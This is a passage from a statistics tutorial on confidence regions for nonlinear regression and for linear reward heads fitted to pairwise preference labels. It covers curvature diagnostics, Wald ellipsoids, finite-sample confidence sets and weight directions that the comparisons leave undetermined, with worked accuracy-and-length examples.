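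This pattern is typical. Bates and Watts computed both curvatures for 24 published datasets, and the intrinsic curvature was smaller than the parameter-effects curvature in every one. This is encouraging because we can reduce the parameter-effects curvature by reparameterizing the model.

### Changing the parameters

In the decay example, let γ = e^(−β), the fraction that remains after one hour. The predictions become γ and γ². The intrinsic curvature before scaling is still 0.5, but the parameter-effects curvature falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The linearised interval for γ runs from 0.13 to 0.87, and converting its end points back gives 0.14 to 2.02 for β.

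We can go further when there is only one parameter. Pázman gives a general recipe, which is to measure the parameter by the distance travelled along the curve of predictions:

φ(β) = ∫ ‖df/dt‖ dt, integrated from any fixed starting point to β.

On this scale, equal steps in φ move the predictions equal distances and the parameter-effects curvature is zero everywhere.

| Method | 95% interval for β |
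|---|---|
| Linearised in β | −0.04 to 1.43 |
| Linearised in γ, converted to β | 0.14 to 2.02 |
| Linearised in φ, converted to β | 0.21 to 2.92 |
| Likelihood | 0.21 to 3.14 |
| Lack-of-fit | 0.20 upwards, no limit |

The remaining gap between 2.92 and 3.14 is due to intrinsic curvature. The likelihood interval contains the same curves however we write the parameters, so we don't have to search for a good scale when we use it.

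We got a different interval for β only because we converted the end points of the interval for γ. If we had instead linearised β = −ln γ and used the standard error of γ, we would have got −0.04 to 1.43 again. Chen and Jennrich (1995), in *Linearization Confidence Intervals in Nonlinear Regression*, point out that the linearised interval for a given quantity is the same under every parameterisation of the model. To benefit from a new scale, we have to construct the interval or ellipsoid on that scale and map its boundary back, which usually turns an ellipsoid into a region of another shape.

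According to Pázman, a scale that removes parameter effects everywhere exists for several parameters only if the surface has zero Riemannian curvature, meaning that it can be flattened without stretching, like a cylinder but unlike a sphere. In *Parameter Transformations for Improved Approximate Confidence Regions in Nonlinear Least Squares*, Bates and Watts (1981) therefore looked for transformations that remove the effects near the estimate. Using predicted values at chosen design points as parameters, as we did with γ, often helps too. In *Accounting for Intrinsic Nonlinearity in Nonlinear Regression Parameter Inference Regions*, Hamilton, Watts and Bates (1982) handled intrinsic curvature by replacing the tangent plane with a quadratic approximation to the surface. Their regions are ellipsoids on the tangent plane, which they then map into the parameter space.

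### Coverage in simulations

Donaldson and Schnabel published the best-known comparison of these methods in 1987, covering linearised regions with different covariance estimates, likelihood regions and lack-of-fit regions. Summarising the results two years later, Boggs and Donaldson reported that linearised intervals for single parameters seem reasonably good in practice, but linearised joint regions "can be very inadequate". One likely reason is that a joint region extends further from the estimate, where the linear approximation is worse, because its multiplier √(p F) grows with the number of parameters. The approximation also has to be accurate in every direction of the parameter space at once.

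Chen and Jennrich simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 14 nonlinear models and recorded how often nominal 95% linearised intervals for 40 individual parameters contained the true values. Coverage was between 93.5% and 96.6% for 35 of the parameters, but between 83.2% and 89.8% for the other five. Peddada and Haseman also found cases where linearised standard errors severely underestimated the true ones.

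*A Note on Parameter-Effects Curvature* (Cook and Witmer, 1984) compares linearised regions with exact ones to test whether the curvatures predict these failures. The curvatures were sometimes small when the linearised region was inaccurate and sometimes large when it was accurate.

The first case is a three-parameter growth model for the weights of 35 pens of turkeys fed different amounts of an amino acid. The intrinsic curvature was only 0.14, but the parameter-effects curvature was 1.14, about twice the cutoff. The linearised regions were close to the exact ones, even though they should have been unusable by the Bates–Watts rule. For the parameter that governs how quickly the response levels off, the linearised interval was −9.58 to −4.67 and the exact interval was −9.68 to −5.06.

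The opposite case is the ratio of two population means. Let θ₁ be the first mean and θ₂ the ratio, so that the second mean is θ₁θ₂. The surface of predictions is a flat plane, so the intrinsic curvature is zero. Cook and Witmer took estimates of 3 for the first mean and 0 for the ratio, with a standard error of 1 for each mean. The parameter-effects curvature was 0.33, below the cutoff of 0.41, but the joint regions differed by 67% on average across the range of θ₁.

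The exact region is (θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₁θ₂)² ≤ 6, and the linearised region is (θ₁ − 3)² + (3θ₂)² ≤ 6. At any θ₁, the exact range for the ratio is 3/θ₁ times as wide as the linearised one, so it is twice as wide at θ₁ = 1.5 and two-thirds as wide at θ₁ = 4.5. The ratio is harder to determine when its denominator, θ₁, is small, but an ellipse centred at θ₁ = 3 is symmetric and cannot be wider on that side. Linearisation distorts the separate interval for the ratio less, but the exact interval is still 32% longer than the linearised one.

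### What a curvature check can certify

Low curvature is evidence that the model is nearly linear close to the estimate. It does not measure the region's coverage, because the cutoff is a convention. When Cook and Witmer showed a series of such regions to several people, few chose the same cutoff as the Bates–Watts rule, and most would have accepted linearised regions with somewhat higher curvature. The rule does prevent the worst failure in the ratio example, since it always rejects the linear approximation when the exact joint region is unbounded.

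With further assumptions, curvature can be used to guarantee a minimum coverage. Kubáček and Tesaříková (2008), in *Linearization Regions for Confidence Ellipsoids*, treat the model as exactly quadratic, with a known error variance, and linearise it at a point fixed in advance. They derive how far the true parameters may be from that point before coverage drops below a chosen level. In their example, a two-parameter saturation curve with five observations, the nominal 95% ellipse covers the true parameters at least 90% of the time if they lie within an ellipse of the same shape, centred on the chosen point and about 1.4 times as wide. The guarantee requires the unknown true parameters to be close enough to the chosen point, which the data can make plausible but cannot confirm.

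Chen and Jennrich's diagnostic directly estimates coverage for a single quantity, such as one parameter or one reward difference. We shift the fitted values in the direction in which the estimate of that quantity changes fastest, refit the model to the shifted values, and divide the change in the estimate by its new standard error. In a linear problem, the plot of this ratio against the size of the shift is a straight line. We estimate the coverage from the bend in the plot, and one extra fit is enough for a rough estimate. The rough estimate was within about two simulation standard errors of the simulated coverage for 39 of the 40 parameters. For the worst of them, the estimate was 85.7% and the simulated coverage was 83.2%. The method assumes that the intrinsic curvature is small.

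One can check a linearised joint ellipsoid by evaluating the actual sum of squares at both ends of each axis, which takes 2p evaluations and no second derivatives. If the linear approximation is good, all the values are close to the limit S(β̂) + p s² F(p, n − p). In the decay example, the limit is 0.70, but the actual values are 2.15 at the lower end and 0.37 at the upper end, so the linearised region extends too far at the lower end and not far enough at the upper end. Agreement at the axis ends does not rule out a poor approximation between the axes, or a separate region of good fit elsewhere.

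None of these checks tests whether f is the right function, or whether the errors are independent and have equal variance.

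## Computing an ellipsoid for a reward model with fixed features

For a linear reward head fitted to n independent preference labels, an approximate 95% confidence region is the set of all vectors θ that satisfy

(θ − θ̂)ᵀÎ(θ − θ̂) ≤ χ²(d), with Î = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Here p̂ᵢ = σ(θ̂·zᵢ) is the fitted probability that the annotator of pair i prefers the first response, and χ²(d) is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Statisticians call this ellipsoid a Wald region. It resembles the least-squares ellipsoid, but it weights each comparison and does not use an estimate of the error variance. The formula assumes that the features φ are fixed and the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

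### Why the least-squares formula fails

Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and length. In 400 comparisons, the first response is more accurate and longer than the second, so z = (1,1), and annotators choose it 300 times. In another 20, the first response is more accurate but shorter, so z = (1,−1), and annotators choose it 12 times. Let yᵢ be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise.

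Least squares needs a numerical reward to fit, and we observe only choices. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives this as the reason for building confidence sets from the logistic loss. We could regress the labels on z after subtracting ½ from each label, since two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. The coefficients would be 0.175 for accuracy and 0.075 for length, which reproduce the observed shares of 75% and 60%. But these coefficients measure changes in probability rather than reward, and for a pair with z = (3,3) they predict that annotators choose the first response 125% of the time.

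The least-squares confidence region would also be wrong. The error yᵢ − pᵢ takes only two values, so it is not normally distributed. If pᵢ = 0.75, the error is 0.25 with probability 0.75 and −0.75 with probability 0.25. Its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which ranges from 0.25 for an evenly matched pair to 0.0475 for a pair where annotators agree 95% of the time. Least squares replaces all these variances with a single s². In the example, s² is 0.191, which is close to the variance in the large group (0.1875) but well below the variance in the small one (0.24).

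The probability of a 0/1 label determines its variance, so there is also no reason to estimate s², and the region uses a chi-squared percentile instead of d times an F percentile. A regression on numerical ratings has to estimate s² from the residuals, because ratings with the same average can vary by different amounts.

### Deriving the region from the likelihood

Rewritten for 0/1 labels, the log-likelihood is

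ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], where pᵢ = σ(θ·zᵢ).

The slope of the logistic function is σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). When we differentiate ℓ, this slope cancels the denominators and leaves

U(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ.

This vector of first derivatives is the score. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ solves U(θ̂) = 0. At the true θ, each term of the score has mean zero and covariance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ. The labels are independent, so these covariances add up to

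I(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ,

which is the Fisher information.

The derivative of the score is −I(θ). It does not depend on the labels, so the actual curvature of the log-likelihood equals its expected curvature. The two curvature matrices of nonlinear least squares, JᵀJ and H, therefore coincide here. Every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also global, because I(θ) has no negative eigenvalues.

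The rest of the argument is approximate. Expanding the score around the true θ gives

0 = U(θ̂) ≈ U(θ) − I(θ)(θ̂ − θ), so θ̂ − θ ≈ I(θ)⁻¹U(θ).

The score is a sum of many independent terms. If no small group of comparisons dominates it, it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, with covariance I(θ). The covariance of θ̂ is then approximately I⁻¹ I I⁻¹ = I⁻¹, and (θ̂ − θ)ᵀI(θ)(θ̂ − θ) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. We don't know the true θ, so we evaluate the information at θ̂, which gives Î.

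Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the same information matrix to decide which comparisons to send to annotators. They point out that each term is the product of how much the responses differ in their features and how uncertain the outcome is. In their analogy, we learn little about either player's ability from a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. It takes about 25 comparisons with p = 0.99 to provide as much information as one with p = 0.5 and the same z.

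### The same calculation as weighted least squares

Newton's method for finding θ̂ repeatedly adds I(θ)⁻¹U(θ) to the current θ. Each step is equivalent to a weighted least-squares regression. Write wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and define an adjusted response

ỹᵢ = θ·zᵢ + (yᵢ − pᵢ)/wᵢ.

Dividing the error in the label by the slope of σ converts it from the probability scale to the reward scale. The adjusted response has variance 1/wᵢ, so the appropriate weight is wᵢ. Regressing ỹ on z with these weights gives the next value of θ.

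In the example, we start from θ = (0,0), so every probability is ½, every weight is ¼, and the adjusted responses are +2 for a win and −2 for a loss. The first regression gives (0.700, 0.300), the second (0.751, 0.345) and the third (0.752, 0.347). Further regressions don't change the first three decimals.

At convergence, the problem has the form of least squares with a known, diagonal error covariance V whose entries are 1/wᵢ. The matrix XᵀV⁻¹X then equals Î. The ellipsoid's coverage is only approximate because V depends on θ̂ and the adjusted responses are not normal.

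### From a trained model to a region

To compute the region for an existing reward model:

1. Freeze the network and switch off dropout. Run both responses of each comparison through the network, record the features that enter the reward head, and subtract them to get z.
2. Refit the head by maximum likelihood, without an intercept or weight decay, until the score is numerically zero. Weight decay pulls the estimate towards zero and early stopping leaves it short of the maximum, so either would put the region in the wrong place.
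3. Compute p̂ᵢ = σ(θ̂·zᵢ) for every comparison.
4. Multiply each zᵢ by √(p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)), stack the results as the rows of a matrix, and compute its singular value decomposition. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues λⱼ of Î, and the right singular vectors are the directions of the axes.
5. Check for eigenvalues that are zero or close to it. The comparisons leave the corresponding directions undetermined, and the region is unbounded or extremely long there.
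6. Compute the semi-axes as √(χ²(d)/λⱼ), and save θ̂ and Î. To test whether a particular θ is in the region, evaluate the quadratic form once.

Training code often minimises the average loss per comparison instead of the sum. If we compute the information matrix from the second derivatives of the average loss, we have to multiply it by n, the number of comparisons. With 420 comparisons, omitting this factor makes every axis of the ellipsoid about 20 times too long.

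The computation is feasible for a full-sized head. With 4,096 features, Î has 16.8 million entries and takes about 134 megabytes in double precision. If the matrix in step 4 is too large to decompose, we can build Î by summing the comparisons' contributions in batches. Each semi-axis of the ellipsoid is about 65 times the standard error in its direction, because the square root of χ²(4,096) is about 65.

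In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the same approach, asymptotic normality with a plug-in covariance, but warn that reward-model data are often collected adaptively and from annotators who differ. These conditions can violate the derivation's assumptions of independence and a common θ.

### Accuracy and length

The example has two groups of comparisons and two parameters, so the fitted probabilities match the observed shares exactly. The log-odds of 300 wins to 100 losses are log 3 = 1.099, and those of 12 to 8 are log 1.5 = 0.405. This gives

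θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.099 and θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.405,

and hence θ̂ = (0.752, 0.347).

The large group contributes 400 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 75 units of information about the sum of the weights, and the small group contributes 20 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 4.8 units about their difference. The matrix Î has 79.8 in both diagonal entries and 70.2 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 150, in the direction (1,1), and 9.6, in the direction (1,−1). With χ²(2) = 5.99, the semi-axes are

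√(5.99/150) = 0.200 and √(5.99/9.6) = 0.790.

As a check, the usual variance formula for log-odds gives 1/300 + 1/100 = 1/75 for the sum and 1/12 + 1/8 = 1/4.8 for the difference.

Inverting Î gives both weights a standard error of 0.235 and a correlation of −0.88. Their separate 95% intervals run from 0.29 to 1.21 for accuracy and from −0.11 to 0.81 for length. All the candidates in this table lie inside both intervals:

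| Weights (accuracy, length) | Predicted share for z = (1,1) | Predicted share for z = (1,−1) | Quadratic form | In the ellipse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.752, 0.347) | 75% | 60% | 0 | Yes |
| (1.20, −0.10) | 75% | 79% | 3.8 | Yes |
| (0.30, 0.80) | 75% | 38% | 3.9 | Yes |
| (1.10, 0.70) | 86% | 60% | 36.9 | No |

The second and third candidates imply very different preferences. In one, annotators value accuracy and slightly dislike length, while in the other, length matters more than twice as much as accuracy. Both predict that annotators choose the longer, more accurate response 75% of the time, and the 20 comparisons where accuracy and length conflict are too few to tell the candidates apart. The last candidate is well outside the ellipsoid because it predicts 86% for the group with 400 comparisons, where the observed share was 75%.

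More comparisons of the first kind, even another 10,000, would shorten only the short axis and leave the long semi-axis at 0.790.

### Leaving out the weights

Some work on active learning, which chooses the comparisons that annotators should label next, replaces Î with the unweighted matrix Σzᵢzᵢᵀ. This matrix depends only on the features, so we can compute it before collecting labels. Shen and colleagues note that it would be the Fisher information if the data came from a linear regression with Gaussian noise. The matrix equals that Fisher information exactly only if the noise has variance 1.

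Using this matrix in place of Î in the confidence region gives an ellipse that is much too small. In the example, the matrix has eigenvalues 800 and 40, so the semi-axes shrink to 0.087 and 0.387. If θ̂ has the normal distribution derived above, this supposed 95% region contains the true weights only about 47% of the time.

Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the unweighted matrix always overstates the information by at least a factor of four in every direction, so every interval derived from it is at most half as wide as it should be. Even if all the pairs are evenly matched, the joint coverage is only 53% with two parameters and 8% with ten.

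Dividing the unweighted matrix by four corrects the calculation for evenly matched pairs. In the example, it gives semi-axes of 0.173 and 0.774, with a coverage of about 92%. The remaining error depends on how one-sided the comparisons are, so no single correction factor works when some outcomes are much more predictable than others. If annotators had chosen the longer, more accurate response 380 times out of 400, the correct short semi-axis would be 0.397. The unweighted one would still be 0.087, and dividing the matrix by four would only double it to 0.173.

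The active-learning papers mostly use these matrices to rank possible sets of comparisons, and a common factor of four doesn't change the ranking. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024), for example, combines an unweighted design matrix with a bound on the norm of the estimate, which limits how flat σ can become. But unequal weights can change the ranking, so *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) maximises the determinant of the weighted information matrix. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to one over the square root of this determinant, so a larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid. The paper also notes that designs based on the unweighted matrix are not guaranteed to be optimal.

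Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. The rules based on the weighted determinant gave better and more stable results than the alternatives, including the unweighted determinant. This supports using the weights to choose comparisons, but the experiments did not measure the coverage of any confidence region.

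### Regions with a finite-sample guarantee

The Wald region's coverage is only approximately 95%, and the approximation can be poor in small samples. Other confidence sets guarantee at least 95% coverage at any sample size if the Bradley–Terry model holds and we know an upper bound B on the norm of θ.

*A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) derives such a set from likelihood ratios. For any fixed candidate θ, the ratio of the labels' likelihood under θ to their likelihood under the true parameters has expected value 1, however many labels we have. The average of this ratio over all candidates with norm at most B also has expected value 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this average ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

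If the true parameters had a much lower likelihood than θ̂, the candidates near θ̂ would push the average above 20. The log-likelihood of the true parameters is therefore unlikely to be far below the maximum. Lee and colleagues show that, with probability at least 95%,

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ) ≤ log 20 + d(1 + log(2BGn/d)),

where G is the largest norm of any feature difference, θ̂ is the best estimate with norm at most B, and 2BGn is at least d. The second term comes from the volume of candidates near θ̂. In a space with more dimensions, a smaller share of the candidates lies close to the estimate, so the bound has to be looser.

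In the accuracy–length example, G = √2. If we assume that θ has norm at most 2, the limit is 19.2. The corresponding limit from the chi-squared approximation is half of 5.99, or 3.0. The first limit is larger partly because it gives a stronger guarantee, that the set covers the true parameters at all sample sizes simultaneously. We can therefore recompute the set after every label and stop whenever we like, whereas a Wald region is designed for a sample size that does not depend on the results.

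This likelihood set is not an ellipsoid. To enclose it in one, we need a lower bound on how fast the log-likelihood falls as we move away from θ̂. That rate depends on the slope of σ, because labels inform us about probabilities, and converting an error in a probability into an error in a reward means dividing by σ′. The factor 1/σ′ is 4 for a reward gap of 0, about 22 for a gap of 3 and about 150 for a gap of 5. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, describe this factor as the difficulty of learning from nearly deterministic feedback.

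The Wald region uses the sigmoid's slope, σ′, at each comparison's fitted reward gap. In the example, 1/σ′ is 5.3 for the large group and 4.2 for the small one. A simple finite-sample proof instead uses the largest value of 1/σ′ that any permitted θ could produce, usually written κ. Here θ has norm at most 2 and z has norm at most √2, so the reward gap can reach 2.83 and κ is 19.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach to turn the likelihood set into an explicit ellipsoid. Without their optional ridge term, it is

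(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σzᵢzᵢᵀ)(θ − θ̂) ≤ κ[log 20 + d(1 + log(4BLn/d))],

where L is the largest norm of a single response's features. If both features are 0 or 1, L is √2 and the semi-axes come out at 0.70 and 3.1. However, the published constant is too small. The proof expands the log-likelihood to second order, and the integral in the remainder contributes a factor of ½ that the final bound omits. Restoring it doubles the right side and lengthens the semi-axes to 0.99 and 4.4. Landolt and colleagues restate the bound with the same constant, so their version needs the same correction.

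The result of Zhu and colleagues contains an unspecified constant C, so it gives no numerical ellipsoid. Its radius is proportional to κ, whereas the radius from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues is proportional to √κ. The main text of Zhu and colleagues computes κ for reward gaps up to LB, but their proof uses 2LB, which is correct because two feature vectors of norm L can differ by a vector of norm 2L. With L = √2 and B = 2, κ is 19 under the first formula and 288 under the second. Zhu and colleagues mainly need the confidence set to prove guarantees about choosing responses, for which the rate at which the set shrinks matters more than the constant.

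Using the curvature at θ̂ avoids most of the dependence on κ. Lee and colleagues derive a second ellipsoid that has Î on the left and replaces the factor 2κ with 2(1 + BG). In the example, its semi-axes are 0.99 and 3.9, hardly shorter than those of the corrected κ-based ellipsoid. It is much smaller than the corrected ellipsoid when we are less sure about the size of θ. If we raise B from 2 to 5, its semi-axes grow to 1.5 and 5.9, while those of the corrected ellipsoid grow to 8.1 and 36.

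Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep the unweighted matrix for computational reasons. Adding one comparison changes Σzᵢzᵢᵀ by a single term, so its inverse takes little computation to update, whereas each new estimate of θ changes every weight in Î. They also point out that avoiding κ in the confidence set does not remove it from their kind of guarantee on the total reward lost during learning. κ also remains in recent work such as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), whose confidence radius includes the square root of the worst-case 1/σ′, plus a term for corrupted labels.

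The regions differ greatly in what they imply about the reward advantage of a longer, more accurate response, θ₁ + θ₂:

| Region, with B = 2 where needed | Short semi-axis | Long semi-axis | Range of θ₁ + θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.200 | 0.790 | 0.82 to 1.38 |
| Unweighted shortcut | 0.087 | 0.387 | 0.98 to 1.22 |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, as published | 0.70 | 3.1 | 0.11 to 2.09 |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, corrected | 0.99 | 4.4 | −0.30 to 2.49 |
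| Lee and colleagues, ellipsoid | 0.99 | 3.9 | −0.30 to 2.50 |
| Lee and colleagues, likelihood set | – | – | 0.42 to 1.86 |

Both valid finite-sample ellipsoids include zero, so we cannot conclude from them that annotators prefer the longer, more accurate response, even though annotators chose it 300 times out of 400. Along the long axis, neither ellipsoid narrows the range we had already assumed, because the disc of weights with norm at most 2 extends no more than 2.1 from θ̂, well inside both ellipsoids.

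The likelihood set is much more informative than an ellipsoid that encloses it. Over the likelihood set, the probability of choosing the longer, more accurate response ranges from 60% to 87%, compared with 69% to 80% over the Wald region. If we need a finite-sample guarantee for a particular θ, we can evaluate ℓ(θ) to check whether θ is in the likelihood set, without enclosing the set in an ellipsoid. The guarantee still depends on B, which we have to justify from outside the data because the norm of θ̂ is an estimate, not an upper bound.

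## Finding the directions that comparisons leave undetermined

If the information matrix Î has a zero eigenvalue, the Wald region is unbounded along the corresponding direction v, for which v·zᵢ = 0 in every comparison. The weight on English was such a direction when every response was in English. Sometimes v·z would be zero in any possible comparison, so collecting more comparisons does not help. In other cases, pairs with nonzero v·z are possible, but the dataset contains none.

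### What no number of comparisons can determine

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how responses compare. When annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, we can also add a different amount b(x) for each prompt x. In a linear head, any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length or topic, cancels out of z, so the comparisons don't determine its weight. Liu and colleagues note the same in their survey for a constant component of the feature vector.

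Economists face this problem when they model choices between products. The manual for the statistics program Stata explains that a variable describing the case, rather than the alternatives, has no single coefficient, because only differences in utility matter. An interaction between a case variable and an alternative variable can still have one. For example, prompt length multiplied by response length differs between two responses to the same prompt, so comparisons can determine its weight.

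Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. If a poem scores 2 and a piece of code scores 1, the poem is not necessarily the better response. A rule that discards every response with a score below zero is also arbitrary. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that learned utilities are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would provide that connection, and the theory of Zhu and colleagues allows them, but annotators may find them hard to make.

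The scale of the rewards is also ambiguous. If an annotator's true weights are w and the noise in their judgements has scale τ, the probability of choosing the first response is σ(w·z/τ). Doubling both w and τ leaves this probability unchanged, which is why Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, treat the noise scale as fixed. The θ in a Wald region is w/τ, so the ratio of two weights does not depend on τ. If the estimated weights for one group of annotators are twice as large as another's, the first group may care more about the features or may choose more consistently. Annotators within a group can also differ in consistency, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each one a separate temperature.

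*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates w from τ by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Then τ is one over the sum of the entries of θ, and w is θ divided by that sum. The weights measure relative importance, but the absolute strength of the preferences remains unknown.

### What a particular dataset leaves undetermined

Each comparison adds a rank-one matrix, p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ, to Î, so the rank of Î cannot exceed the number of comparisons. With 2,048 features, 1,000 comparisons leave at least 1,048 independent directions undetermined. The factors p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) are positive for any finite estimate, so the undetermined directions depend only on the feature differences zᵢ, and we can find them before anyone labels a pair.

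The rank can be much lower than the number of comparisons. A second label on the same pair doesn't increase the rank. Pairs taken from rankings also add less than their number suggests. If annotators rank four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and we split each ranking into every possible pair, as InstructGPT's developers did, we get 6,000 comparisons. But the six feature differences for each prompt are all linear combinations of just three of them, so the rank is at most 3,000. A head with 4,096 features would still have at least 1,096 undetermined directions.

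However, shared features can link responses that nobody compared. If each response had its own free score, we could determine the scores up to a constant only if comparisons connected all the responses. Li and Xu prove that a weaker condition is enough for linear rewards. We divide the responses into groups that comparisons connect, and subtract each feature's group mean from its values. If the weights are otherwise unconstrained, they are identifiable if and only if the resulting feature matrix has full column rank. In one of their examples, annotators compare responses with features (0,0) and (1,1), and responses with features (0,1) and (1,0). No comparison connects the two pairs, but together they determine both weights, as two kinds of comparison did for accuracy and length.

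An identifiable combination of weights may still have no finite maximum likelihood estimate. If the 1,000 feature differences are linearly independent, some θ gives the chosen response the higher reward in every pair, whatever the labels are. Scaling up that θ always raises the likelihood, so no finite θ maximizes it. This problem, called separation, can also occur when Î has full rank.

### A procedure for finding the weak directions

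1. Put the features on a common scale. Either divide each feature by its standard deviation over a stated set of responses, or scale each column of the weighted matrix, whose rows are √(p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ))zᵢ, to length one. There is no need to subtract means, because they cancel out of z.
2. Compute the singular values of the scaled matrix, and count those that are zero up to rounding error. Rounding in the features themselves can hide a zero. A network that runs in 16-bit precision may keep only two or three significant digits, which adds small spurious differences in directions where the responses actually agree.
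3. Name the directions with the smallest singular values. If the features have names, look at the largest entries of each singular vector v. Coordinates of a hidden state have no names, but we can sort responses by v·φ and read those at both ends.
4. Write each quantity of interest as h·θ. It is identifiable only if h has no component along the undetermined directions. Report the region for identifiable combinations only, and replace d in the chi-squared percentile with the rank of Î.

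A single response's reward often fails the test in step 4, so we report it relative to a reference response to the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as a reference, so that the comparisons cover more of the resulting differences.

For directions that are only weakly determined, regression software reports condition indices. SAS's *The REG Procedure* defines these as the square roots of the ratios of the largest eigenvalue to each eigenvalue, and calls the largest index the condition number. It cites a rule by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch that dependencies may begin to affect the estimates when the condition number is around 10, and that numerical error may become substantial above 100. The program also lists how much each direction contributes to the variance of each coefficient, which helps identify the coefficients involved in a weak direction.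 The thresholds are for linear regression, and we cannot use them to judge whether a reward difference is precise enough for a given use.

Many theoretical papers avoid undetermined directions by assumption. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) assumes identifiability, while Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero. The second assumption is harmless if every response has its own indicator feature and the comparisons connect all the responses, because the comparisons then determine the weights up to a constant added to every weight. With other features, it can give misleading estimates. In the English-only dataset, where the estimated weight on citing sources was about 1, the sum-to-zero rule would set the weight on English to −1, with the same small standard error, although no comparison involved another language.

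Li and Xu instead set the component of θ along each undetermined direction to zero. Exactly one such vector gives the same probabilities as the true parameters for all the compared pairs. The zero components are still a convention, so we should not report them as estimates.

### Changing the units

Suppose that a reward model has two features, length in hundreds of words and number of bullet points. In 500 comparisons, the first response is 100 words longer and has five more bullet points, and annotators choose it 400 times. In another 25, it is 100 words longer with the same number of bullets, and they choose it 15 times. The groups contribute 80 and 6 units of information, so

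Î = 80(1,5)(1,5)ᵀ + 6(1,0)(1,0)ᵀ,

which has diagonal entries 86 and 2,000 and off-diagonal entries of 400. Measuring length in words instead leaves the predictions unchanged, but the 95% ellipse changes a great deal:

| | Length in hundreds of words | Length in words | Columns scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-axes | 0.054 and 1.02 | 0.0026 and 0.21 | 1.7 and 13 |
| Direction of the long axis | Almost entirely length | Almost entirely bullets | Length against bullets, equally |
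| Area | 0.17 | 0.0017 | 71 |
| Condition number | 19 | 79 | 7.4 |
| Standard error of the reward for 100 more words | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Standard error of the reward for 100 more words and five more bullets | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

We would call the weight on length poorly determined if we measured length in hundreds of words, but the weight on bullets if we measured it in words. Scaling the columns leads to the more sensible conclusion that the data hardly distinguish the effect of length from that of bullets. SAS notes that Belsley, Kuh and Welsch scale the matrix in this way before they compute condition indices. Dividing instead by standard deviations over some set of responses would give different axes and a different condition number, so we have to state the scaling with the result. Only the number of exactly zero eigenvalues is the same in all units.

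The standard errors in the last two rows do not change because the units cancel. If an invertible matrix A transforms the features, a feature difference h becomes Ah and Î becomes AÎAᵀ, which leaves the variance of the reward difference, hᵀÎ⁻¹h, unchanged. We can summarise a whole region by averaging this variance over a stated set of response pairs. The average depends on which pairs we choose, but unlike the units of a hidden state, that choice has a practical meaning.

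The criteria that Shen, Sun and Ton list for choosing comparisons differ in whether the features' units can affect the choice. Minimising the determinant of the covariance matrix gives the same choice in any units, because a change of units multiplies the determinant for every set of comparisons by the same factor. Minimising the variance of predictions for specified responses also gives the same choice in any units. Minimising the trace, which is the sum of the weights' variances, can give a different choice after a change of units.

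### What a ridge penalty adds

A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood, which adds λ to every eigenvalue of the information matrix. No eigenvalue is then zero, so the confidence region is bounded. The penalty is equivalent to giving the weights independent normal priors with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

Along an undetermined direction of length one, the penalised estimate is 0 and its standard error is 1/√λ, as in the prior. The 95% interval is ±1.96 if λ = 1 and ±19.6 if λ = 0.01, however many comparisons we have. In a direction with eigenvalue λⱼ, the data supply a share λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ) of the precision. Reporting this share next to each interval shows which intervals come mostly from the penalty.

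Software that adds a penalty to the average loss can make an undetermined direction look better determined as the number of comparisons, n, grows. A penalty of λ on the average loss is equivalent to nλ on the sum, so the standard error in that direction is 1/√(nλ). With λ = 0.01, it falls from 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons to 0.01 at a million, even if no comparison bears on that direction.

The penalty also depends on units. With λ = 1, the prior standard deviation for the effect of 100 extra words is 1 if length is measured in hundreds of words and 100 if it is measured in words.

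Other priors have a similar effect. *The Missing Coefficients* proves that if the prior treats the weights and the temperature as independent, comparisons cannot change the distribution of the undetermined components given the determined ones. Comparisons can still narrow an interval for an undetermined component if the prior links it to a determined one. The method infers a person's weights on up to 29 reward dimensions. With 29 dimensions, the weights have 28 free directions because they sum to one, and 10 comparisons can inform at most 10 of them.

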